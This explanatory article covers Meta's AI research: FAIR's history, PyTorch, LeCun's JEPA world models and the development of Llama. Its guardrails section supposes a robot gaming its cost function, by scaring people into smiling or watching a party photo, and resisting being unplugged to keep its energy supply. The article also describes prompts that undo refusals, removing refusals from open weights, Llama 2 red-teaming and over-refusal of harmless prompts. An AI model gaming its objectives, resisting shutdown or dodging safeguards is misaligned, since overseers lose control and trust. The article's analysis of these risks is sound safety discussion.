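# Meta's AI organization: open research, Llama, and the push for superintelligence

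## What is Meta's AI organization, and where did it come from?

Meta Platforms is the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg founded it as Facebook, renamed it Meta in 2021 and is still its chief executive, and his shares give him voting control. Most of its revenue comes from advertising. Campaign Asia's *Meta hits $200 billion revenue milestone on AI-powered ad surge* puts its revenue for 2025 at $200.97 billion, and advertising made up nearly 97% of the total in the last quarter of that year. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, 26% more than a year earlier, and 3.64 billion people using its apps on an average day in September.

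Meta uses AI to sort posts and choose advertisements, as it did long before chatbots became popular, and increasingly offers it as a product that people use directly. This work is now in one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, including AI infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

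The main dates are these:

- December 2013: Facebook founds Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a long-term research lab under Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University (NYU).
- February 2023: Meta releases Llama, the first in a family of language models that outsiders can download. New versions follow until April 2025.
- June 2025: Meta invests $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and, as Fortune (2025) reported, brings over its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new MSL. FAIR becomes one team inside it.
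- November 2025: LeCun tells colleagues that he will leave at the end of the year to start his own company, according to a memo described in Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup (1)* (2025).
- April 2026: MSL releases its first model, which the company presents in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Most of the Muse family is proprietary.
- October 2026: the company announces its most capable models to that date in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

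### How a language model works

Llama and the Muse language models generate answers by continuing a text. The software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

A very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, determines those probabilities. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August 2026, has 30 billion of them. The weights start out random, so the model's first guesses are random too. During training, the developer's software goes through an enormous amount of text, compares each guess with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable.

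Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. A common rule of thumb for a network that uses all its weights on every token is six operations per weight per token. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would then take 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. That takes thousands of specialised chips, which explains much of the capital spending above.

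After this process, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They compare the result with other models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability, for example when the test questions were in its training text.

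Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send text in and get text back. The developer can watch for misuse and can alter or withdraw the model at any time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. Anyone with good enough hardware can run the model in private or fine-tune it, including to remove the refusals that the developer trained into it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. "Open source" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that they have enough information about how it was made to do so. Publishing the weights alone does not meet that standard.

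### Why Facebook wanted a research lab

In 2013 Facebook already used simple machine learning to decide what people saw in their News Feed. That year Zuckerberg, his chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer and other executives were asking what would sustain the company over the next ten or twenty years, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook’s artificial intelligence lab*. Some of their engineers had been trying out convolutional neural networks, layered programs that are good at recognising images. Zuckerberg liked what he saw and hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. He then tried to recruit LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks at Bell Labs and used them to read bank cheques.

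Schroepfer told Fortune (2020) that Facebook had long avoided research with no direct tie to a product, and that creating FAIR "was a big change for the company". According to The Next Web (2020), the company made the change because he and Zuckerberg had come to see AI as critical to Facebook's long-term future.

LeCun described his recruitment to Ball, who interviewed him for NYU's Center for Data Science, of which LeCun was the founding director. He was not looking for a job when Facebook first called him and Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher in Montreal, for advice. Schroepfer then asked whether LeCun would join, but he said he was happy at NYU and would not move from New York, and he suggested other people. He gave Zuckerberg the same answer by telephone. After LeCun visited California and spoke with Zuckerberg again in person, they agreed that he would run the lab, stay at NYU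 part-time and work from an office at 770 Broadway, just up the street from the university.

LeCun did not list open publication among his conditions in that interview, but in 2015 he told Popular Science that to attract the best people, a lab needs ambitious long-term goals, some freedom for researchers, and great openness about its results. He said this "lined up" with Facebook's own philosophy, so by his account Zuckerberg did not have to be talked into openness. LeCun did not have to fight for a budget either. In a *Financial Times* interview quoted by Futurism, he later described the company he joined as a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche".

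Facebook announced the lab on 9 December 2013, during the main machine-learning conference, which Zuckerberg attended to endorse it. Drobnis (2013), in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduced LeCun's post of that day, which gave the lab the "ambitious, long-term goal of bringing about major advances" in AI. The press described the lab's purpose in more commercial terms. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013), for example, described a centre that would use the social network's trove of data. Besides LeCun and Zuckerberg, the founders were Rob Fergus, a computer-vision researcher from NYU, and the engineer Serkan Piantino.

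New York also had advantages for recruiting. LeCun told Ball that the city had many people with experience in industrial research, and that many Europeans would move there but never to California. In June 2015 FAIR opened a Paris office of about five people, who were to work with INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. The whole lab then had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers. Though small, it attracted well-known researchers. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, came as a consultant, and Léon Bottou, who had built neural-network software with LeCun since 1987, left Microsoft to join.

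By December 2018, when Facebook published a review of the lab's first five years, FAIR also had offices in Montreal, Tel Aviv, Seattle, Pittsburgh and London. Montreal was an obvious choice because Bengio and his students worked at the university there. In 2018 Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive, took charge of both research and applied AI. LeCun gave up day-to-day management but stayed on as chief AI scientist. LeCun had founded FAIR to create human-like intelligence, but Fortune reported in 2020 that Pesenti hated the term "artificial general intelligence", the industry's name for much the same thing. After the company became Meta in 2021, the F in FAIR came to stand for "Fundamental".

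### Publication by default

FAIR's researchers wrote up their results and posted them publicly, whereas most corporate laboratories of the past patented their results or kept them private. LeCun told Popular Science that "pretty much everything we do is published", and FAIR also released much of its code. Facebook was a little more cautious in 2018, saying that its teams published "early and often" and released code, data sets and tools "where possible".

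The lab also kept ties to academia. LeCun continued teaching at NYU and kept his students and postdocs there. He planned to focus his NYU group more on principles and less on applications, since some projects were better suited to an industrial lab. Facebook teams outside FAIR were responsible for shipping products. The Language Technology group, for instance, built the translation service that 330 million people were using by 2015. FAIR's scientists could therefore spend years on a question even if no product was expected soon. They worked for three years on a replacement for the translation methods of the day before publishing it in 2017.

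In 2014, for example, FAIR's researchers chose to attach a memory to a neural network. Networks of the time could learn during training, but typically couldn't store new facts once in operation. After the researchers gave the system a short summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, it could correctly answer that Frodo was in the Shire at the end and the ring was in Mount Doom. No one at Facebook had a use for this at the time, though Schroepfer was soon telling developers that systems that understood context would show people more of what they cared about.

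LeCun's scientific argument for working this way was that intelligence was too hard a problem for any one company. He called the film plot in which a lone inventor builds a thinking machine before everyone else "completely impossible". The history of generative adversarial networks gives his argument some support. In this method, one network produces fake images while a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Researchers at the Université de Montréal proposed it in 2014 but demonstrated it only on toy problems. Starting in 2015, FAIR published a series of papers that used the method to produce realistic pictures, and in 2017 it published a variant that trained far more reliably. Other groups then built on those papers.

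### PyTorch

FAIR's most widely used product was a tool. To train a network, software must work out for each weight how the error would change if that weight rose a little, and then move the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Doing this by hand for millions of weights is impractical. PyTorch, which FAIR announced at the beginning of 2017, does it automatically. A researcher writes the network as an ordinary Python program. PyTorch records each operation as the program runs, then works backwards through them to find all the slopes, running the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. To change an experiment, the researcher edits a few lines of code.

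According to Facebook, only a handful of FAIR researchers started PyTorch. They built on Torch, an older open library that LeCun's team had been improving with researchers at Twitter and Google's DeepMind, and added acceleration software from Intel and Nvidia. Less than two years later, PyTorch was the second-fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Speakers from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Caltech came to its first developers' conference in October 2018, and the teaching companies Udacity and fast.ai used PyTorch in their courses. Version 1.0 took in parts of Caffe2, Facebook's framework for running networks on phones, so that a team could move a model from research into a product without rewriting it.

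Competitors came to depend on PyTorch too. Tesla used it for Autopilot. OpenAI made it the company's standard in January 2020, and ChatGPT, the chatbot Meta later rushed to catch up with, runs on software that began at FAIR. In 2022 Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch by moving it into a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

### What Facebook got in return

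The first benefit of openness was in recruiting. Researchers build careers on published work, and at a lab that hides its results they would have to give up public recognition. LeCun made openness part of how he recruited, and the well-known researchers he hired within two years suggest that it worked, though Facebook's money and his own reputation must have helped.

Outsiders also improved the software Facebook gave away. Companies that adopted PyTorch had a reason to find its faults, and students who learned it already knew the company's tools if they later joined Facebook. Nvidia built FAISS, FAIR's library for finding similar items among billions, into its own software for graphics chips.

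Facebook also used FAIR's research in its products. LeCun boasted in 2015 that an idea that worked could reach 1.5 billion people within a month. By Facebook's count, switching to neural translation made translations 11% more accurate on average and 2.5 times as fast to deliver. fastText, a FAIR program that sorts text by topic or type, was handling 19 languages on the platform by 2018. Facebook used image-recognition research to describe photos automatically for blind users and to detect objectionable content. An early project to represent posts, photos and people as lists of numbers, so that software could measure how alike they were, had obvious uses in ranking the News Feed, and Facebook was already applying it in a limited way to hashtags. Five years later Meta again said that vision and translation research was contributing to its products. These are the company's accounts of its own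 lab, and they don't give a dollar value for the research, but the uses they describe are specific and close to the core of the business.

One objection is that Facebook could be open because it sold advertising space, not AI. Its users and their data protected that business. A competitor who downloaded fastText got a fast text classifier but did not gain any of Facebook's users. A company that charges for access to its models, by contrast, gives away its product when it publishes one.

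I think LeCun's argument and this objection are compatible, because they concern different sides of the ledger.

He described what a company gains from openness, while the objection is about what it gives up. Facebook gave up almost nothing in 2013, but Meta has more to lose now. It offers Muse Wonder to outside developers through its own API, and in October 2026 it told investors that it expected MSL's work to open "significant new revenue opportunities".

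## What kind of AI did Yann LeCun's group want to build?

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a plan for building the human-like intelligence that he had founded FAIR to create. He asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, when self-driving software was still far less reliable after millions of simulated trials. His answer was that people already have a world model when they start. They know enough about how heavy objects move to predict, without having to crash, that taking a bend too fast will end badly. He wanted machines to acquire this kind of knowledge mostly by watching, and then to plan with it. In what he called a position paper, he proposed a way to combine ideas that, he said, other researchers had almost all formulated already.

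### Planning as a search for the lowest cost

In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator module adjusts all the others to the task at hand.

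Suppose the current state is s[0] and the actor proposes the actions a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model works out the consequences one step at a time:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost of the plan is the sum of the costs of the predicted states:

total cost = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor then changes the actions to lower this total. It can use the same mathematics as training, but it adjusts the actions instead of the weights. For a car approaching a bend, keeping the current speed might have a cost of 100 because the world model predicts a skid, while braking might have a cost of 2 for the lost time. The system brakes, looks at the road again, and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s, but they traditionally wrote the model and the cost by hand. In LeCun's version, the system learns the world model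 and part of the cost.

Planning like this is slow, so LeCun also wanted the system to train a faster module to imitate its finished plans, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking. For long tasks, he proposed a stack of world models. The top one would plan a commute as a drive to the station followed by a train ride, and the lower ones would fill in the details, down to individual muscle movements. He did not know how the configurator would learn to break a task into subgoals, and called it "the most mysterious" part of the proposal.

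### How JEPA works

The world model is the hardest part to build, and LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) for it. Much of what a camera records is impossible to predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. A model that generates video still has to produce these details, but a JEPA predicts a summary of the scene that can leave them out.

Training works as follows:

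1. Take two related inputs, x and y. For example, x could be a video with some patches hidden, and y the full video.
2. An encoder network turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, called its representation. An encoder also turns y into a representation, s_y.
3. A predictor network guesses s_y from s_x. It may also receive a variable z for anything that x leaves open, such as whether a car at a fork will turn left or right.
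4. The training software adjusts the weights to reduce the distance D between the guess and s_y.

In LeCun's notation, the quantity to minimise is

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

The encoders can reduce the distance to zero by outputting the same list of zeros for every input. The predictor is then always right, but the representation contains no information about the world. Researchers call this representational collapse.

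One way to prevent it is to also train the model to give mismatched pairs a high E. LeCun argued against this because the number of mismatched examples needed can grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He preferred to make the representations carry as much information as possible. VICReg, which he published with two colleagues in 2021, does this by measuring how the numbers in the representation vary across a batch of examples. It penalises numbers that barely change, which rules out the list of zeros, and numbers that rise and fall together, because they repeat the same information. The variable z needs a limit too, because if it could hold as much information as s_y, the predictor could copy the answer from z and ignore x.

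### From images to robot arms

FAIR built several systems on this principle. I-JEPA (2023) learned from still images and, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), needed much less computing than rival methods. V-JEPA (2024) extended the method to 2 million videos. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 1 billion weights on 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of footage. They prevented collapse with a different method from VICReg's. The training software sets the weights of the encoder for y to a slowly moving average of the other encoder's weights, rather than adjusting them directly.

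The model was good at recognising movement. On a benchmark of people handling objects, it named the action correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the best rival FAIR tested in the same way. When it had to predict what a cook in a kitchen video would do one second later, the right action was among its top five guesses 39.7% of the time. The previous best system, built on a language model eight times the size, managed 27.6%. The new model's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead. Training on eleven times as much data raised its average score across six recognition tests by only one percentage point, and the larger encoder raised it by 1.5 points.

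Assran and colleagues then tested whether the model could control a robot. They froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-weight predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a public collection of robot-arm recordings. The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. This version, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how a given movement of the robot's hand will change the representation of the scene.

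A person gives the software a photograph of the desired result. The software samples 800 possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. It keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the photograph's representation, samples again around them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts over. FAIR tried this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each, and compared the results with those of Octo, an open model that learns to imitate human-controlled robots.

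| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The samples are small, and the gap between 70% and 75% is a single trial out of 20. It's also odd that the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, though it received extra photographs of the intermediate steps for the longer task.

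The researchers also adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, to plan in the same way. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, even with a tenth as many samples, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. At those rates, a pick-and-place attempt of 18 movements would take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task in the tests. These results support LeCun's view that generating every pixel is wasteful, although FAIR adapted Cosmos itself and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

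The result still falls far short of the 2022 plan. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned only one movement ahead. People had to supply the subgoals, the job LeCun had given to the configurator. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

### LeJEPA and AMI Labs

The moving-average trick works, but researchers had no good theory of why. LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University proposed a replacement in *LeJEPA* (2025). They proved that, if nobody knows in advance what the representations will be used for, the safest shape for their distribution is an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud with the same spread in every direction. They therefore added a term, SIGReg, to the training objective to push the representations towards that shape. This also prevents collapse, because representations that are all identical can't form such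 a cloud. They tried the method on more than 60 network designs, with up to 1.8 billion weights.

After leaving Meta, LeCun continued this work at his new company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, AMI wants to build systems that understand the world, remember, reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". It hopes to work with manufacturers, biomedical firms and robotics companies, and eventually to develop a "universal world model". LeCun gave no date for AMI's first model.

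The most important research from his group since then is a theorem, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026). A JEPA could make good predictions from a shortcut that has little to do with the real causes of its input. David Klindt of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, LeCun and Balestriero proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA recovers the real variables, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation. The conditions include that those variables themselves follow a Gaussian distribution and that the training data covers the possibilities evenly.

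They tested this on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the data covered the joint angles evenly, the learned representation explained about 95% of the variation in the true angles. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, it never explained more than 50%. This is a difficulty for the wider programme, because a useful robot spends its time pursuing goals, so the recordings it makes at work would be the wrong kind of training data. A second preprint from the same week reported that current world models are brittle.

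Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg does not produce the round cloud in practice, and that this goal conflicts with the part of the training that makes representations predictable. Their looser version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image collection with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Klindt's proof still holds, but the findings raise doubts about whether real training runs meet its conditions. The paper also improves the method, so it hardly counts against JEPA as such.

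### The case against language models

LeCun's best-known technical argument against language models concerns the way they write, one token at a time. PPC Land reported a seminar at NYU in which he called such models doomed. Let e be the probability that a given token takes the answer off every path that could still end in a correct one. If e is the same for every token, and nothing later can repair the damage, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

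(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this gives a chance of 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. In posts copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller but said it cannot remove the problem. Halving e only doubles the length the model can write with the same chance of being right.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether the assumptions hold for real systems, especially those that check their own output. The assumptions have two separate problems.

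Errors aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a question tends to make many mistakes in the same answer. If one in ten 1,000-token answers contains ten errors and the rest contain none, the model averages one error per 1,000 tokens, but 90% of its answers are correct. With independent errors at the same average rate, about 37% would be correct.

A model can also correct its mistakes. If it corrects 95% of them, the effective error rate e falls to 0.00005 and the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises to 95%. An outside test that reliably recognises correct answers can help even more, because it can pick out a correct answer from several attempts. Ten independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of being correct, give a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. Such tests exist for computer programs and formal proofs, but not for most essays or medical advice.

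Programming is a good test of the argument because one wrong token can break a program, and useful programs often run to thousands of tokens. LeCun said in 2026 that language models are "becoming really good at generating code", though he denied that this would lead to human-level intelligence. By his formula, a model would need to average no more than one fatal error in about 14,000 tokens to have an even chance of writing a 10,000-token program correctly in one pass. Coding systems don't have to be that accurate, because they can run the program, read the error messages and try again. Their success doesn't refute the formula for a single unchecked pass, but it does mean the formula is a poor guide to what language models can do.

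World models have the same difficulty. V-JEPA 2-AC also feeds its predictions back in when it predicts several steps ahead, and Assran and colleagues report that its accuracy drops as it does so. The robot compensates by taking a new picture after every movement, much as a programmer runs the code to check it.

LeCun's argument about video is stronger. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. He also pointed out that people never write down much of what they know about the physical world. The comparison with Cosmos gives his argument some support. However, his 2022 claim that it was "essentially impossible" to give a language model a new goal on the fly has not held up, since users now do so by typing an instruction. FAIR itself connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos,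 and suggested using one to let people give robots goals in words. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, but his old group's results suggest that the two kinds of model can be useful together.

### Guardrails as costs

LeCun (2023) called his design "objective-driven AI" in his lecture slides. He also presented it as a safer kind of AI. At the NYU seminar he said that language models "are not controllable". Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal is only a likely continuation of the text, and a clever prompt can make it less likely. An objective-driven system would predict the results of each plan before acting and reject plans with a high cost, whatever the user had asked for.

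The cost consists of a trainable critic, which estimates future costs, and an intrinsic cost, which contains the basic drives and guardrails that the designers build in. LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost must be immutable so that the system cannot drift towards bad behaviour as it learns. The intrinsic cost could be high, for instance, when a robot is holding a dangerous tool, and low when it perceives joy in people nearby.

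An advantage of this design is that engineers can read the explicit objectives and inspect a plan and its predicted results before the machine moves. But a cost function that the system can't change is only as good as what the designers wrote. For example, the cost function of the robot that likes to perceive joy depends on what its perception module reports, so the robot could do equally well by making people happy, frightening them into smiling, or pointing its camera at a photograph of a party. A better planner would find more of these solutions. LeCun also suggested a drive to keep energy supplies full, which would give a robot a reason to stop people from unplugging it. The Decoder reported that he thinks fears of AI systems deceiving people are exaggerated, but he agrees that the result will depend on how humans define the goals and guardrails.

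Other difficulties come from the design itself. LeCun's formula adds the costs together, so a large gain can outweigh a guardrail. If breaking a safety rule adds 3 to the cost and finishing the task subtracts 10, the planner breaks the rule. Designers could forbid such plans outright, but the system would still have to recognise them. A JEPA learns to leave out details that are hard to predict, and a guardrail can't respond to a child in the road if the representation doesn't include the child. The costs also wouldn't be immutable to everyone, since anyone who downloaded an open-weight version could edit them.

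A limit on a robot's own movements is much easier to enforce than a rule against hurting people, because it requires no understanding of the world. FAIR's planner considered only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because the model's training data contained few larger ones, and no choice of goal could make it propose a longer one. FAIR's robot experiments did not test rules that require understanding the world, since V-JEPA 2-AC's planner minimized only the distance from the goal photograph.

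## How did the Llama models develop?

Eight months after LeCun published his plan for machines that learn by watching, other researchers at Meta released Llama, the kind of model he was arguing against. Over the next two years Meta made it larger, trained it on far more text and turned it into an assistant. These were the main releases, with context length meaning the amount of text a model can take into account at once:

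| Release | Date | Weights | Training tokens | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion | 1.0 to 1.4 trillion | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 2 trillion | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 128,000 |
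| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 109 billion, 17 billion per token | 40 trillion | 10 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion, 17 billion per token | 22 trillion | 1 million |

### Llama 1: small models, long training

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute. They found that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text, and they recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected that this advice ignores the cost of running the model. They found that a model with 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion tokens, so a developer could spend more on training a small model and get a good one that was cheaper to run.

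Training a smaller model on more data saves computation overall only if the model is used enough. At roughly six operations per weight per token, training the smallest Llama (6.7 billion weights) on a trillion tokens takes about 4.0 × 10^22 operations, compared with 1.2 × 10^22 for the recommended 10-billion-weight model. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so the smaller one saves 6.6 × 10^9 operations on every token it processes. If the two are equally good, the smaller one uses less total computation after processing about 4.3 trillion tokens. It also needs less memory, which matters more to someone with a single computer; even the 13-billion-weight Llama ran on one graphics chip.

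That model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, on most of the benchmarks Meta tried. The largest Llama took about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips. It was competitive with Google's PaLM, a model eight times its size, but scored a few points lower on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The researchers suspected this was because they had used too few books and academic papers. All the training data was publicly available, and two-thirds of it came from the web archive Common Crawl. Authors later sued Meta over some of the books.

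Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023, but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. A week later, on 3 March, someone uploaded the weights as a torrent, which lets users copy a file from one another without a central server, and posted the link on the message board 4chan. The same day, a user proposed adding the link to the instructions in Meta's code repository. Meta had the model-sharing site Hugging Face take down copies on 6 March, and two weeks later it asked GitHub to remove a script that downloaded the weights. GitHub complied, but people kept sharing the torrent.

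### Llama 2: training on human preferences

GenAI, the product-driven group Meta formed in 2023, built Llama 2 and allowed most businesses to use it. The group changed the network only slightly from the first Llama and put most of the new work into Llama 2-Chat, a version for conversation.

Contractors first wrote example prompts and good answers to them. Millions of such examples were already available from other sources, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model improved when the team set these aside and used a few thousand better ones. The team stopped collecting examples at 27,540. It then compared 180 human answers with the model's own and found that the model's were often as good, so it moved much of the contractors' effort from writing answers to judging them.

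For each comparison, a contractor wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one, and rated how much better it was. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons and used them to train reward models. A reward model is a copy of the language model that outputs a score for an answer instead of the next token. If r_c is the score of the chosen answer and r_r the score of the rejected one, training reduces

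loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and m is larger when the contractor strongly preferred one answer. When m is zero, the loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because an answer can be helpful to the person who asked but unsafe, such as clear instructions for making a bomb. The helpfulness model matched the contractors' choices on only 63% of pairs of answers, and the safety model on 65%. People also disagree about close calls. When the contractor had found one answer significantly better, the figures rose to 81% and 94%.

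The researchers used these scores to improve the chatbot over several rounds. At first they relied on rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-weight model generated several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on it. They also trained the smaller models on the large model's best answers. By the third round the chatbot had become worse at rhyming, which they fixed by bringing back the best answers from earlier rounds.

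Later they added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that updates the weights after each batch of scored answers. It maximised

reward − β × distance from the original model

The penalty discouraged the chatbot from giving strange answers that scored well but people disliked. The reward came from the safety model for prompts marked as risky or answers with a safety score below 0.15. Otherwise it came from the helpfulness model.

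### How safe was Llama 2?

More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to make the chatbot misbehave. Meta trained later versions on what they found. For the smallest model, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

Meta also generated safer answers by putting an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a dangerous prompt. It then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. The method sometimes made good answers vague, so Meta kept a new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

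More safety training led the model to refuse more harmless requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it for safety.

Meta gave only the chat models safety training, but it also published the untuned models. On a test of hateful language, the untuned 70-billion-parameter model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat version. Touvron and colleagues told developers to do their own safety tuning before using the untuned models, but Meta couldn't check whether they did.

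In Meta's comparison on about 4,000 prompts, human judges preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat on 36%, preferred the ChatGPT of the time on 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% a tie. The prompts did not cover programming or reasoning, where Llama was weaker. Before it was tuned for chat, the model solved 29.9% of the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4. On MMLU it scored 68.9%, close to GPT-3.5 but more than 17 points behind GPT-4.

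### Llama 3.1: catching up with closed models

Meta closed most of that gap a year later, mainly by using more compute and better data. The total for the largest Llama 3.1 model was about

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, and is almost 50 times the compute used for the largest Llama 2. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, the run would have taken 67 days without interruptions, but there were many, with faulty graphics chips alone causing 148.

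Meta chose the size by training much smaller models, with at most 16 billion weights, and working out how the best balance between weights and text changed with compute. Extending the trend to the full compute budget suggested a model with 402 billion weights trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta took the idea behind Llama 1 much further with the smaller models, training the 8-billion-weight version on about 75 times as much text as would have made the best use of its training compute, and the model was still improving at that point.

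The developers also used Llama 2 to help choose the training text. They gave it a description of the quality they wanted, used it to classify web pages, and trained a faster program to reproduce its classifications. About half of the final mix was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and 17% was computer code.

For fine-tuning, Meta kept the written examples and rejection sampling but replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO). Instead of using a reward score, DPO trains the model directly on pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against an earlier copy of the model. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta found that DPO needed less compute for large models and worked better.

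Meta published these results for the finished model, in percent:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Llama beat GPT-4 on all four tests and came close to the newer GPT-4o, though it was clearly behind Anthropic's Claude on science questions. Until then, people who wanted to run a model privately or study its weights usually had to accept a much weaker one. Now they had one near the best available, and companies could use it to improve their own smaller models. However, Meta could not withdraw the released model if someone found a dangerous use for it.

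Few people could run the largest version at home. At the usual two bytes per weight, it takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of combined memory on the eight graphics chips in one of Meta's training servers. Smaller models were more practical, and Meta added versions with 1 billion and 3 billion weights in September 2024.

### Llama 4: a mixture of experts

All the models through Llama 3 were dense, meaning they used every weight for every token. Meta considered a mixture-of-experts design for Llama 3 but chose a dense one because it was easier to train reliably. Meta switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4.

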